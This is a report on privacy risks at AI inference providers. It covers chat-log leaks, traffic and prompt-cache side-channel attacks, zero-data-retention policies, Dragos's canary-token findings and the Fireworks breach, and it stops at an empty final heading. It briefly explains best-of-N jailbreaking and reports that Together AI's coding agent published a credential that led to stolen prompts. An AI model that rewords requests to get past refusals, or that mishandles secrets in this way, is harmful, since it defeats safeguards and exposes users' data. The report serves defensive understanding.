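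Images, video and audio took up about 98% of the space in the 302.ai leak. The chats and documents took up little space but probably contained most of the business secrets. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) also mentions business documents. Some logs came from the customer-support chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer. People who wrote to that chatbot may never have heard of 302.ai and could not have known that it stored their messages.

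302.ai took the files offline after Cybernews contacted it. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had accessed or downloaded them, but ruling that out would require a complete record of downloads from the bucket, which outside researchers normally cannot see. Malicious access is unproven in both cases, whereas criminals did steal data from Fireworks in October 2026.

The app Chat & Ask AI exposed even more conversations. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that a security researcher had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users because the app's database service was misconfigured. Each user's file contained their complete chat history. The researcher copied a million messages from 60,000 users for analysis.

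### Reading encrypted traffic

An eavesdropper can learn something about a conversation without any log. Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model generates it. The usual encryption hides the text but not its length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

If each encrypted message is 50 bytes longer than the text it contains, messages of 54, 58 and 55 bytes contain 4, 8 and 5 characters, as the words in "Stop warfarin today" do. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues trained a language model to turn sequences of these lengths back into sentences. In this 2024 attack, they reconstructed 27% of answers and inferred the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Several providers then began to add random padding or send tokens in batches, which, according to *SkillWatermark*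 (2026), makes the attack ineffective today.

McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tried to infer only the topic. They wrote 100 questions about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering questions from the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages. They scored each classifier out of 100% on how well it found these questions without false alarms. The best classifier scored at least 97% on 17 models. It did worst on Amazon's and Google's models, scoring between 71% and 84%.

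Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) considers an eavesdropper watching 10,000 conversations, only one of which is about the chosen topic. For many models, it projects that every conversation the attack flags would be on that topic, although the attack would find only 5–50% of conversations on that topic. Microsoft warns that the amount and variety of its test data limit the projection.

The experiment was too small to show that an eavesdropper could trust every alarm. Suppose an eavesdropper watches 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are on the topic, and finds 200 of them. If the attack wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others, it also raises about 1,000 false alarms. At that rate, the full set of 11,716 unrelated questions in the experiment would produce only about one false alarm, and could easily produce none. The experiment does show that encrypted traffic reveals the topic under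 controlled conditions, where the attacker knows which model is answering and has trained on similar questions.

The researchers tested three defences:

| Defence | Attack's score before | Attack's score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Even reductions that look this small can matter when the topic is rare. Before any fix, one model on Microsoft's service had a score of 93.4%. For that model, McDonald and Bar Or projected that only 2.3% of the attack's alarms would be right in the 10,000-conversation scenario, with the attack set to find a tenth of the target conversations. It is therefore plausible that random padding has reduced the danger to a level that Microsoft no longer considers a practical risk.

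OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not respond. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research. Users can protect themselves by turning off streaming, where the service allows it, or by using a VPN, which adds another layer of encryption.

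Later work shows that services that do not hide these patterns are still exposed. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran ten open models on their own server and recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges. A classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the type of prompt, such as summarising or writing code, with 76.7% accuracy. Guessing among the six prompt types would be right 17% of the time. However, the test used only 60 different prompts, and real users ask a far wider range of questions. The researchers also tested teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis and clinical reasoning, and identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy.

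### Guessing prompts from a shared cache

A shared cache can reveal one customer's prompt to another, because an answer starts sooner when the new prompt begins with the same text as a cached one. An attacker who sends a guess and gets an unusually fast answer learns that someone else has recently sent that text.

Suppose every request from a clinic begins with a template that the attacker knows, followed by a surname and a diagnosis. If there are 1,000 plausible surnames and 1,000 plausible diagnoses, an attacker who can confirm the surname first needs at most 2,000 guesses. If the cache matches only long blocks of text, the attacker has to guess the surname and diagnosis together, which could take up to a million guesses. The attacker also has to finish before the host clears the cache, and each wrong guess enters the cache too, so the attacker learns nothing by repeating it.

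*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then another sent a prompt that shared the first 95%, and the researchers compared its response times with those for entirely new prompts. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft (for a model used in text search), shared a cache between customers. Using times measured from the customer's side, the researchers could tell cached prompts from new ones with an average precision of 0.71 to 0.90, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. After they reported the problem, at least five providers made changes, such as separating customers' caches.

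A router can undo this separation. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found that all three kept customers' caches apart when used directly. Two customers who went through OpenRouter shared caches at all three, because OpenRouter sent their requests under its own account and each host treated them as one customer. At Groq, every test prompt matched text cached from the other customer, compared with 4.8% at OpenAI. Fireworks did not report cache use in this test, but its response times showed that the customers shared a cache there too.

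Fahey used random letters and did not try to recover anyone's real prompt, so the experiment proves that customers shared caches but not that an attacker could easily read a contract from one. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after Fahey sent an invitation. Customers who gave OpenRouter their own account key for the host had separate caches.

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) attributes three earlier attacks, which reconstructed prompts with 100% success in tests, to how hosts label cached text. The label depends only on the tokens, so identical text from two customers gets the same label. The paper proposes including the customer's identity in the label and protecting it with a secret key, so that one customer's guess can never match another's text. For this to work through a router, the router would have to send the host a separate identifier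 for each user, which could be a code that does not name them.

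## What does "zero data retention" promise, and has it held?

If a host keeps its promise of zero data retention (ZDR), a thief who breaks in later will find no record of what users typed. But the host still has to read each request while the model processes it, and may store data the promise doesn't cover, such as the time of the request and the number of tokens.

Customers can't look inside the host to check whether it keeps its promise of zero data retention (ZDR), but they can plant fake secrets in their prompts and see whether anyone uses them. The industrial cybersecurity company Dragos did this on a large scale in 2026 and caught outsiders using secrets from prompts marked ZDR.

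### Why hosts keep logs

To bill by the token, a host has to record the account, the time and the number of tokens, but not the text. Zero data retention covers only the text, so the host still keeps these records, and someone who obtains them could infer more from them.

Debugging often requires the text of a request. If a clinic complains that a summary left out an allergy, the host's engineers may need the original notes to reproduce the mistake. Hosts also test new software on samples of real requests, since invented ones rarely contain the abbreviations and typos of a busy ward.

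Some companies also want the text for training or improving models, and they pay little for it. OpenRouter gives a 1% discount to customers who let it use their text, so a clinical firm that spends $2,000 a month would save $20 a month by sharing its patients' notes.

Misuse detection is the hardest purpose to reconcile with ZDR, because some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker rewords a forbidden request hundreds of times until the model answers one version. If each version has a 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who tries 300 has a 78% chance of at least one success. A host that keeps logs can see the repeated refusals and close the account. A host that stores no text could still count refusals, but an attacker can spread the attempts over many accounts, and the host may then need to compare the text of the requests to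 link those accounts.

### What the main hosts store

The rules differ in what a host stores by default and in what it exempts from its own promise.

| Company | Usual storage of prompts and answers | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days; none for approved ZDR customers | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm; some features store conversations |
| Anthropic, for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 30 days | Up to two years for flagged material; a temporary exemption from storage for some businesses using Fable 5 |
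| Fireworks, for open models | Volatile memory only | One interface stores conversations for 30 days unless the developer switches this off |
| OpenRouter | None unless the customer opts in | Possible child abuse imagery; each host behind the router has its own rules |
| Together AI | None by default for accounts opened since a leak in 2026 | Holders of older accounts may have to switch ZDR on |

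The law can override a promise to delete, as when a US court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chat logs. OpenAI said the order did not affect its ZDR customers, because it had never stored their data. Some laws restrict storage instead. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) cites Chinese rules, in force since August 2023, that forbid AI services from unlawfully retaining records that can identify a user. The rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China.

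### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule for business users of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that some customers with existing zero data retention contracts had to turn on storage to use the new models. Many businesses declined, as did the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests the reasoning of AI models. The foundation would not run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions.

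Anthropic's main reason for the rule was cyberattacks. Its help centre mentions spying by governments and best-of-N jailbreaking, both of which a host can miss if it looks at one request at a time. In a risk report in August, the company predicted that customers used to ZDR would dislike the rule, and that it could lose business if rivals did not adopt the same rule.

OpenAI did not follow, and in late summer it promised to offer ZDR with its most capable models to approved businesses that build them into their own software. It also announced Private Safety Processing, a system for detecting attacks spread over many requests. The system is meant to scan the conversations and report only a label for the type of activity, without showing the text to OpenAI's staff.

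A day later, news leaked that Anthropic would soften its rule, and the company confirmed it. Under its new programme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, businesses with ZDR contracts will still have to keep their conversations for 30 days, but on their own servers or with a cloud provider such as AWS, Google or Microsoft. They can manage the encryption keys themselves. Anthropic's software will check the stored conversations for misuse.

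The two plans are more alike than the companies' announcements suggest. OpenAI's plan lets customers keep conversations on their own servers or store them encrypted on OpenAI's, with keys that OpenAI says its staff don't have. The second option leaves no readable log at OpenAI, but the text is still stored there. In both plans, software written by the AI company has to decrypt the text to scan it. DeepLearning.AI's article points out that a promise that employees cannot see the data doesn't cover the company's systems.

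Storage on the customer's side also has drawbacks. The firm with 500 employees would have to keep about 210,000 records that it might prefer to delete, and an intruder in its cloud account could take them. The firm would at least control who can open them, which it can't do with a log on Anthropic's servers. Neither company has disclosed exactly what counts as a cyberattack or as unsafe. A hospital that hires people to test its own defences would want to know, because their requests could look like an attack.

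Which rule applies to a business depends on its contract and where it buys the model. When DeepLearning.AI's article appeared, Anthropic's help centre still listed a 30-day retention period for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on every platform. But Anthropic had also said that, until the new programme opened in the fall, eligible businesses could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without having their conversations stored. AWS's documentation still has its own 30-day rule for the same two models. A business without a written exemption should assume that its conversations are stored.

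OpenAI offers zero data retention to approved customers. Its system for scanning without reading is newer, and OpenAI has published a white paper about it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference, which relies on isolated hardware.

### How a planted key identifies a prompt

Between July and November 2026, Dragos tested the promises from outside by sending about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Moore (2026) published the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks* on 19 November. HD Moore is Dragos's chief research officer and created Metasploit, a well-known tool for testing computer security.

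Each prompt contained canary tokens, fake secrets that raise an alarm when someone uses them, including web links, passwords and keys to AWS accounts. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the keys worked but their accounts were empty. Because each secret appeared in only one prompt, anyone who used it must have got it from that prompt or from a copy.

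An invented example shows how much one alarm can reveal:

| Key | Sent on 22 October | Route | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:05 | Directly to host A | Someone used it at 19:20 |
| 2 | 14:06 | Directly to host B | Nobody used it |
| 3 | 14:07 | Through a router to host B | Someone used it three days later |

The first key shows that someone obtained the prompt within five and a quarter hours, at host A or at another company to which host A had passed it. The third key could have leaked at the router, at host B, or at a third company to which the router had sent the request without saying so. The second key, which Dragos sent directly to host B, did not leak. This is slight evidence that host B was not the source of the third key's leak, but a single pair of requests proves little. If the pattern holds over hundreds of pairs, the likely source is the router or one of its other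 suppliers.

Dragos also traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it could not identify, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). One seller was secretly adding about 1,000 tokens to every prompt. A customer could notice this from the token count, because a 200-token question would reach the model as 1,200 tokens.

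### Three hosts with intruders

Dragos found attackers stealing data from at least three hosts. The earliest break-in was in mid-July, and none of the hosts knew about the intruders until Dragos told them.

In the largest case, Dragos had sent one host a couple of hundred AWS keys, each in a single request, during a few short periods in late October. The attacker took every request from those periods. Some of the keys were in requests the host had rejected before any model ran.

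The attacker tried some keys within hours. The Hacker News describes attempts to list the accounts' storage, search the AWS services that store passwords, and create keys for running models on Bedrock. The attacker also tried to add new users, who would keep their access even after the owner revoked the stolen key. These attempts produced tens of thousands of requests to AWS. If the accounts had been real, one careless prompt could have given the attacker access to a company's files.

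On 1 November the same attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for testing computer security, but only to check that the keys still worked. The tool identifies itself to AWS as "artex-agent" or "artex-judge-r121". Dragos found neither name on any public list of warning signs and recommends that companies search their own records for both.

At the other two hosts, some of the stolen requests were marked ZDR. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. An intruder can copy requests as they arrive, even if the host never stores them. A stolen ZDR request therefore doesn't prove that the host broke its promise, since the host may have deleted its own copy on time.

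### Sellers who read their customers' prompts

*Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) also found prompts leaking without any break-in. On one marketplace for inference, each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers offered models very cheaply, switched on logging and collected the prompts that arrived. A seller can afford to charge less than the computing costs if it expects to find something valuable in the prompts. *Dragos* also found that some of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces runs on stolen keys, which may keep sellers' costs low.

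The people who used these secrets seemed to be individuals at home. One of them, on a Mac with a French broadband connection, typed in passwords from two prompts to try to log in to Dragos's test servers as the administrator. Someone on the same machine then tried several AWS keys.

Dragos had sent one of those keys through a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. That router's customers didn't know this, so they could not have checked the sellers' privacy rules. The router's operator later told Dragos that it had stopped the forwarding.

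### Links that a Chinese lab opened

The third finding concerns an AI lab in China that Dragos's report does not name. Between July and October, the lab's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models. They also opened the links in about two-thirds of the requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", a share that should have been close to zero if the marks had worked. If anything, this share was higher than the share for all requests, perhaps because marked requests took different routes.

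The same systems opened links from prompts that Dragos had sent to American hosts offering the lab's models. A host running an open model on its own machines doesn't need to contact the model's maker, so if the maker's systems open a link from a prompt, the host has probably passed the prompt on. A hospital that chose an American host to keep its notes out of China would have had no sign of this.

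A program on another cloud later tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only those in prompts for this lab's models. In another case, someone posted a secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link. Dragos had disclosed only its first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had another source for the rest.

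Like the Chinese companies, one large American provider kept opening a secret link long after the request. Dragos had sent the link in a single request to the provider's search service, which was still opening it more than two months later. A search service may have to open a link to answer a question, but it is hard to see why it would need to do so two months later.

### What the alarms prove

Dragos saw when someone used a secret, from which machine, and what they tried to do with it, but it had to infer how that person had obtained the prompt. The table compares some of its conclusions with other possible explanations.

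| What Dragos observed | What Dragos concluded | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone used keys from requests that the host had rejected before a model ran | The attacker copied requests as they arrived at the host | The host logged rejected requests, and the attacker read the log |
| Keys sent to two hosts were tried from one rented server | One attacker had probably broken into both hosts | Someone bought the keys from two thieves |
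| The hosts processed the test prompts alongside real requests | The attackers almost certainly copied real requests too | The attackers kept only text that looked like a key or password |
| A secret link appeared in a chat 24 days later | Someone was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt | Someone was reading a stored list of links |

Dragos's explanation of the largest theft is plausible, because an attacker who copied all incoming traffic for a few short periods would get every request, including the rejected ones. But a thief could also have found the same requests in a debugging log that an engineer had switched on for those periods. The difference matters to customers because a host that applied ZDR to its debugging logs would have prevented theft from the log but not the copying of incoming traffic.

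The conclusion about real customers is stronger, because a thief who doesn't know which prompts are bait has no reason to take only those. Even a thief who keeps only keys and passwords would take real ones too. The number of stolen requests could be large. OpenRouter alone handles roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, according to Miller. A host with a thousandth of that traffic would process about 520,000 requests an hour, at 2,000 tokens per request.

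The test does not show what share of all hosts leak, because Dragos chose widely used services rather than a random sample. Its two million prompts are also not independent tests, since a thousand prompts sent on the same afternoon to one host with an intruder may all set off alarms.

The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that a host is safe either. If Dragos sent 2,000 prompts to a host and nobody used the secrets in them, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.15% of prompts would lead to an alarm, assuming that the risk was the same for every prompt. At that rate, the firm with 210,000 requests a month could still have up to about 315 of them leaked. Dragos would also miss thieves who read prompts without using the secrets. Someone who wanted to know about the purchase of Harbour Notes could read the lawyer's whole trace and never try the access key.

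An opened link is weaker evidence of theft than a used key. Security software often opens links automatically to check for malicious pages, and a model with web access may open one to answer the question. There is no such innocent explanation for logging in with an AWS key from a stranger's prompt and creating new users. Still, when a system opens a link weeks after a request marked ZDR, someone has stored at least part of that request.

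### How the router and the hosts replied

OpenRouter responded on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It announced that it had removed three hosts and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one host). It also said that it had notified all customers who might be affected and that the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

OpenRouter withdrew ZDR status from some of the 125 endpoints as a precaution, so 125 is not the number that broke the promise. It had not named the three hosts by 1 December. Cornelißen points out that neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has said these are the three with intruders, so they may or may not be the same. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously, and is checking whether hosts forward requests to others. It will restore an endpoint's ZDR status only after validating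 the endpoint.

OpenRouter also warned users of models from the Chinese company MiniMax by email that third parties might have read their prompts and answers. According to *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026), someone had opened test links 40 to 130 hours after the requests. OpenRouter removed the models' zero data retention (ZDR) label and advised customers to replace their keys.

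MiniMax published its explanation on 24 November. It said its security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. The requests included some that OpenRouter had identified as ZDR. MiniMax said it had recorded only links and internet addresses, and that in the requests it checked, it had found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties. It switched the system off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed and deleted the links from its logs.

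A security scanner would explain why machines opened the links, but scanning them would still violate ZDR as ordinarily understood, because the links were part of the customers' text. Many private links work for anyone who has them, so a scanner that opens one may receive the document behind it. Deleting the stored links protects customers from a later theft, but it also leaves outside investigators with less evidence for checking MiniMax's account.

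The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relays a Reuters report in which Dragos said MiniMax's cloud infrastructure had exposed confidential data, even from users who had opted out of storage. Moore said unidentified parties had accessed the data. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers who had used three of them to treat any secret they had sent as exposed.

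Novita, another host, said an error had caused some requests for MiniMax models to be forwarded to MiniMax's own service more widely than customers had been led to expect. It acknowledged that third parties could have read or stored the text, but according to Cornelißen it gave no dates. Customers therefore have to assume that any MiniMax request they sent through Novita may have been forwarded to MiniMax.

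According to Phala's notice, an intruder took over a server that Phala was using for customers without all of its usual protections, and could read requests during processing. The notice covers requests sent through OpenRouter to one DeepSeek model between 21 October and the early morning of 8 November.

In a similar incident on 8 November, an intruder took control of a server at another host, NEAR AI, through a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the company's models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have watched requests during processing, even those in the company's confidential mode, which relies on isolated hardware. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users and found two customers' keys in logs. Deleting answers promptly would not have protected live requests from an intruder already on the server.

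### Together AI's leaked credential

Together AI lost prompts that it had stored on purpose. To test its software, it had collected samples of customers' requests to the models MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 and kept them in a private repository on Hugging Face. Most of the samples dated from four days in June and July 2026.

One of Together's AI coding agents was working on a public project called xorl when it included a credential for the private repository in code it published on GitHub, a site where developers share software. The company's automatic scanner detected the credential and the company reversed the change, but an outsider had already copied the credential and used it to download the samples (Faisal, 2026, *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*).

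The outsider searched the samples for credentials to other services and tried them. Five were Dragos's canary tokens. This strongly confirms Dragos's method, because Together had no interest in exaggerating the problem, yet it matched the alarms to a theft from its own storage. When Together disclosed the leak on 21 November, it was still checking whether the samples also contained customers' real credentials.

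Together said it had no reason to believe the outsider had shared the samples, and that it understood they had since been deleted. It hired forensic investigators, contacted the police and promised to tell affected customers directly. Its chief executive, Vipul Ved Prakash, apologised. The company began to use credentials that expire sooner or give less access, to check every proposed code change for credentials, and to control its coding agents more strictly.

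Together also made ZDR the default for new accounts. This addresses the cause of the leak more directly than a better scanner does, since the thief could take the samples only because Together had kept them, in some cases for months after answering the requests. ZDR would have made little difference at Phala and NEAR AI, where intruders could watch requests during processing.

### What a customer can set and check

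A router's ZDR setting filters which hosts can receive a request. When a developer sets "provider.zdr" to true on OpenRouter, requests go only to endpoints that OpenRouter lists as ZDR. A separate option, "provider.data_collection", allows hosts that may store data unless the developer changes it to "deny". Turning off training in the account settings is weaker, because it excludes hosts that train on prompts but not those that only store them. None of these settings can stop a listed host from storing the text or sending it elsewhere.

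Dragos advises customers to choose the hosts behind a router themselves, check that privacy settings change where requests go, and avoid reseller marketplaces. Fewer companies can read a request sent directly to a large provider. Customers can also plant their own canary tokens. A clinic that puts a fake AWS key in one request a day would learn of some thefts that its host had missed, at almost no cost. Using a different key each time would let it identify which request leaked.

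Keeping secrets out of prompts limits the damage no matter what the host does. Taiwan's government bars its staff from giving confidential or personal information to outside AI services, and Hong Kong's has similar rules, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*. A software firm can keep passwords and keys out of its prompts, but a clinic that wants summaries of patient notes has to give the model the sensitive text.

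Such a clinic could run an open model on its own machine. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists costs $6,950, though Dragos thinks running a model locally makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work. The clinic would also have to check its software settings, because Ollama, a program for running open models locally, has a cloud mode that sends prompts to someone else's computer.

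## What happened when a company hosting other firms' models was breached?

Fireworks, which hosts open models, suffered two breaches in October 2026. The attackers accessed customers' stored keys and tokens, parts of their datasets and some incomplete model weights. They also obtained keys to customers' storage. Three of those customers have published their own notices: Uber, the coding software company Cursor, and Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, according to Greig.

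### Two breaches in three weeks

On 6 October Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to the company's first bulletin, summarised in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder had reached the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. An evaluation job tests a model on a set of examples, and environment variables are settings that a program reads when it starts. Customers had stored keys and tokens there, probably so that jobs could fetch test data or have another company's model grade the answers.

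The second breach began on 23 October, when attackers compromised a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they used the provider to reach those machines and ran what Fireworks calls an "unauthorized workload", which exposed more customer data. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day and has seen no successful break-in to its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

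Fireworks hired Unit 42 to investigate and, in an update on 9 November, reported much wider losses than it had in its first bulletin on 9 October.

| Material | Bulletin of 9 October | Update of 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' secrets | Accessed in a limited number of accounts | Accessed in a limited number of accounts |
| Account and billing details | No sign of access | Accessed |
| Datasets | No evidence of access | Parts accessed in a limited number of accounts |
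| Model weights | No evidence of access | Incomplete weights accessed in a limited number of accounts |
| Live requests and answers | No evidence of access | No evidence of access |

The billing details included addresses, invoices, balances and records of use, but no card numbers, which Fireworks doesn't store. The attackers also saw the names and descriptions that customers had given to their models and datasets. These can reveal confidential plans, for example if a company names a dataset after a secret acquisition.

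The second breach explains at least some of the difference, since it happened two weeks after the first bulletin. But "no evidence" also means little three days into an investigation, when nobody has had time to check most of the records. UNN's *Стартап Fireworks AI, який підтримує Nvidia, зламали вдруге за кілька тижнів* (2026) reports that the attackers accessed tens of thousands of files in the second breach. Fireworks is still investigating and has not ruled out finding more.

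### Uber's driver's licences

The earliest theft of customer data with a known date happened on 7 October, one day after Fireworks discovered the misuse. *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026), citing Uber's notice to the attorney general of Iowa, reports that an intruder used a provider's credentials to open Uber's cloud storage and took images of driver's licences, along with names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Uber has confirmed that the provider was Fireworks. The theft affected 149,346 people, according to a Texas filing of 13 November cited in *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées* (Lazzaroni, 2026). Earlier reports of about 7,870 people covered only three states.

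Fireworks had begun to contain the breach on 6 October but evidently had not yet disabled all the stolen credentials. It told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection. By 13 October the investigation had established that the intruder had accessed Uber's data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026). Uber filed its notice in Iowa four weeks later.

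Fireworks warned Uber on the same day that it published a bulletin reporting no evidence of access to customers' datasets. The warning and the bulletin could both be accurate if the bulletin covered only datasets on Fireworks' own systems. CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026) explains that Uber itself had created the storage so that Fireworks could do its work. A customer who read the bulletin could easily have missed this distinction and assumed its data were safe.

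Uber said its security systems raised no alert because the intruder had logged in with valid credentials. A security team can also monitor where a login comes from and how many files the account opens. But a host that processes images in bulk may open thousands of files on an ordinary day, so the volume alone might not have looked unusual.

The credentials did not give access to Uber's other systems, which limited the damage. Uber had found no misuse of the data when it sent its notices, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026), and it is offering the drivers free credit monitoring. The drivers cannot change their dates of birth, so the risk of identity theft will last for years.

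### From Cursor's traces to a tampered extension

A stolen key did much more damage at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket where the two companies shared data. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, the attacker obtained this key through Fireworks and copied data from the bucket. The key was read-only, so the attacker could not change anything there.

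The bucket held traces of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. Cursor could use them to train models because the users had not switched on its Privacy Mode. The traces came from fewer than 0.05% of users, and most were probably of little interest to a thief. But a few contained credentials that Cursor had failed to redact, and the attacker used these to get into some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used.

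The attacker took three kinds of data from those tools: archived source code, customer support emails and summaries of some users' conversations with coding agents. The attacker also found credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team. Another credential, from Cursor's internal data, gave the attacker access to the server that delivers extensions (add-ons for the editor) to users. On 29 October, the attacker used that access to replace the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a tampered copy. Anthropic's own systems were not involved.

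According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the copy sent details of the user's computer to the attacker, added a key that would let the attacker log in, and tried to open a remote connection about once a minute. The connection failed on most computers because the attacker's code had errors and the extension lacked administrator rights. The copy was online for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. Cursor first named one tampered version and reported no evidence of others, but later named two.

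Cursor switched off Fireworks' key only after its own monitoring had detected the intruder. Cursor does not say when the key was stolen, so it could have been stolen in either breach. Cursor's account fits Fireworks' statements, since both describe the loss of customers' secrets. Fireworks' list of what it lost could not have included the traces, source code or emails, because the attacker took those from Cursor.

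Cursor accepts part of the responsibility because it stored the traces, issued the key and ran the systems that the attacker later reached. It also kept credentials in the traces after coding sessions ended, sometimes for a year or more. Fewer than 0.01% of customers had credentials exposed in the traces, but those few exposures were enough to start the attack chain, so Cursor's percentages are a poor measure of the harm.

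### Notion's chat transcripts

Notion learned about its losses in stages. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks first contacted Notion on the evening of 2 November, nine days after the attackers had reached the development machines. Fireworks said the attackers had accessed a small set of data, which Notion found to be made-up test data. By the next morning Notion had disconnected its systems from Fireworks, and on 4 November it deleted all its data there.

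On 6 November Fireworks told Notion that the attackers might have accessed customer data after all. Two days later Fireworks sent the final set of affected data, which contained transcripts of people's chats with Notion's AI assistant. On 9 November Notion informed the affected customers, who make up fewer than 1% of its workspaces (customers' shared accounts). Notion's deletion on 4 November had come too late to protect these transcripts.

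Notion calls the transcripts from the vast majority of affected workspaces "unattributable". They had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from, and they did not include the results of tool calls. The lawyer's trace about Harbour Notes would therefore have lacked the retrieved contract and the access key, but it would still have included the lawyer's question. A reader can still identify people from what they typed. Notion tells affected customers to treat the data as exposed and to replace any passwords they pasted into a chat.

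Notion could match the transcripts to their owners, since it lets affected customers review their own chats inside their workspaces. It presumably did this by comparing the stolen text with its own records. The transcripts are "unattributable" to a thief who has only the file, but someone who also had Notion's records, or even one side of a conversation from another leak, could trace more of them to their owners.

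Notion's account seems to conflict with Fireworks' statement that it had no evidence of leaked prompts or answers, but both could be true if Fireworks meant only requests to its live service. Notion had used Fireworks to run open models inside its product and to classify past chats for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Only the Insights transcripts leaked. They began as prompts and answers, but Fireworks received them as a dataset to classify.

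### Why the attackers could reach so much

Fireworks offers zero data retention (ZDR) by default on its inference service, Training SDK and Nexus. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) reports that Fireworks found no impact on any of the three. This is some evidence that ZDR worked, though it is the company's own finding and the investigation isn't over.

Zero data retention (ZDR) does not suit training and evaluation, which need data to be stored for hours or days. If the clinical firm had fine-tuned its model at Fireworks, its live requests might have disappeared within minutes while 30,000 patient notes, the checkpoints and a key for the evaluation job stayed in storage. The firm could have truthfully told a hospital that its host kept no prompts, even though the host still held the patient notes.

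Fireworks' development systems also gave the attackers a way to customer data. Engineers use such systems to try out software, and companies often protect them less strictly than the systems that serve customers. Weaker protection is safe only if the development systems hold neither customer data nor credentials for accessing it. The attackers moved from an outside provider through Fireworks' machines to customer data in about a day, so Fireworks had not fully separated its development systems from that data. A customer could hardly have spotted this risk beforehand, since it had no contract with the provider and may never have heard of it.

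The losses at Uber and Cursor had a different cause. Both companies had kept their data in their own storage, but Fireworks held keys to it that worked from outside its network. Anyone with the keys could read the files without accessing Fireworks' servers again. Cursor has since restricted such keys to specific networks where its providers allow it, so that a thief cannot use them from another network.

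The dates and the companies' statements support the view that the three cases were one attack that spread, but David points out that no public statement confirms a single intrusion behind all three. One group may have stolen the credentials and sold them to others, who used them in different ways.

### Stealing access to AI models for resale

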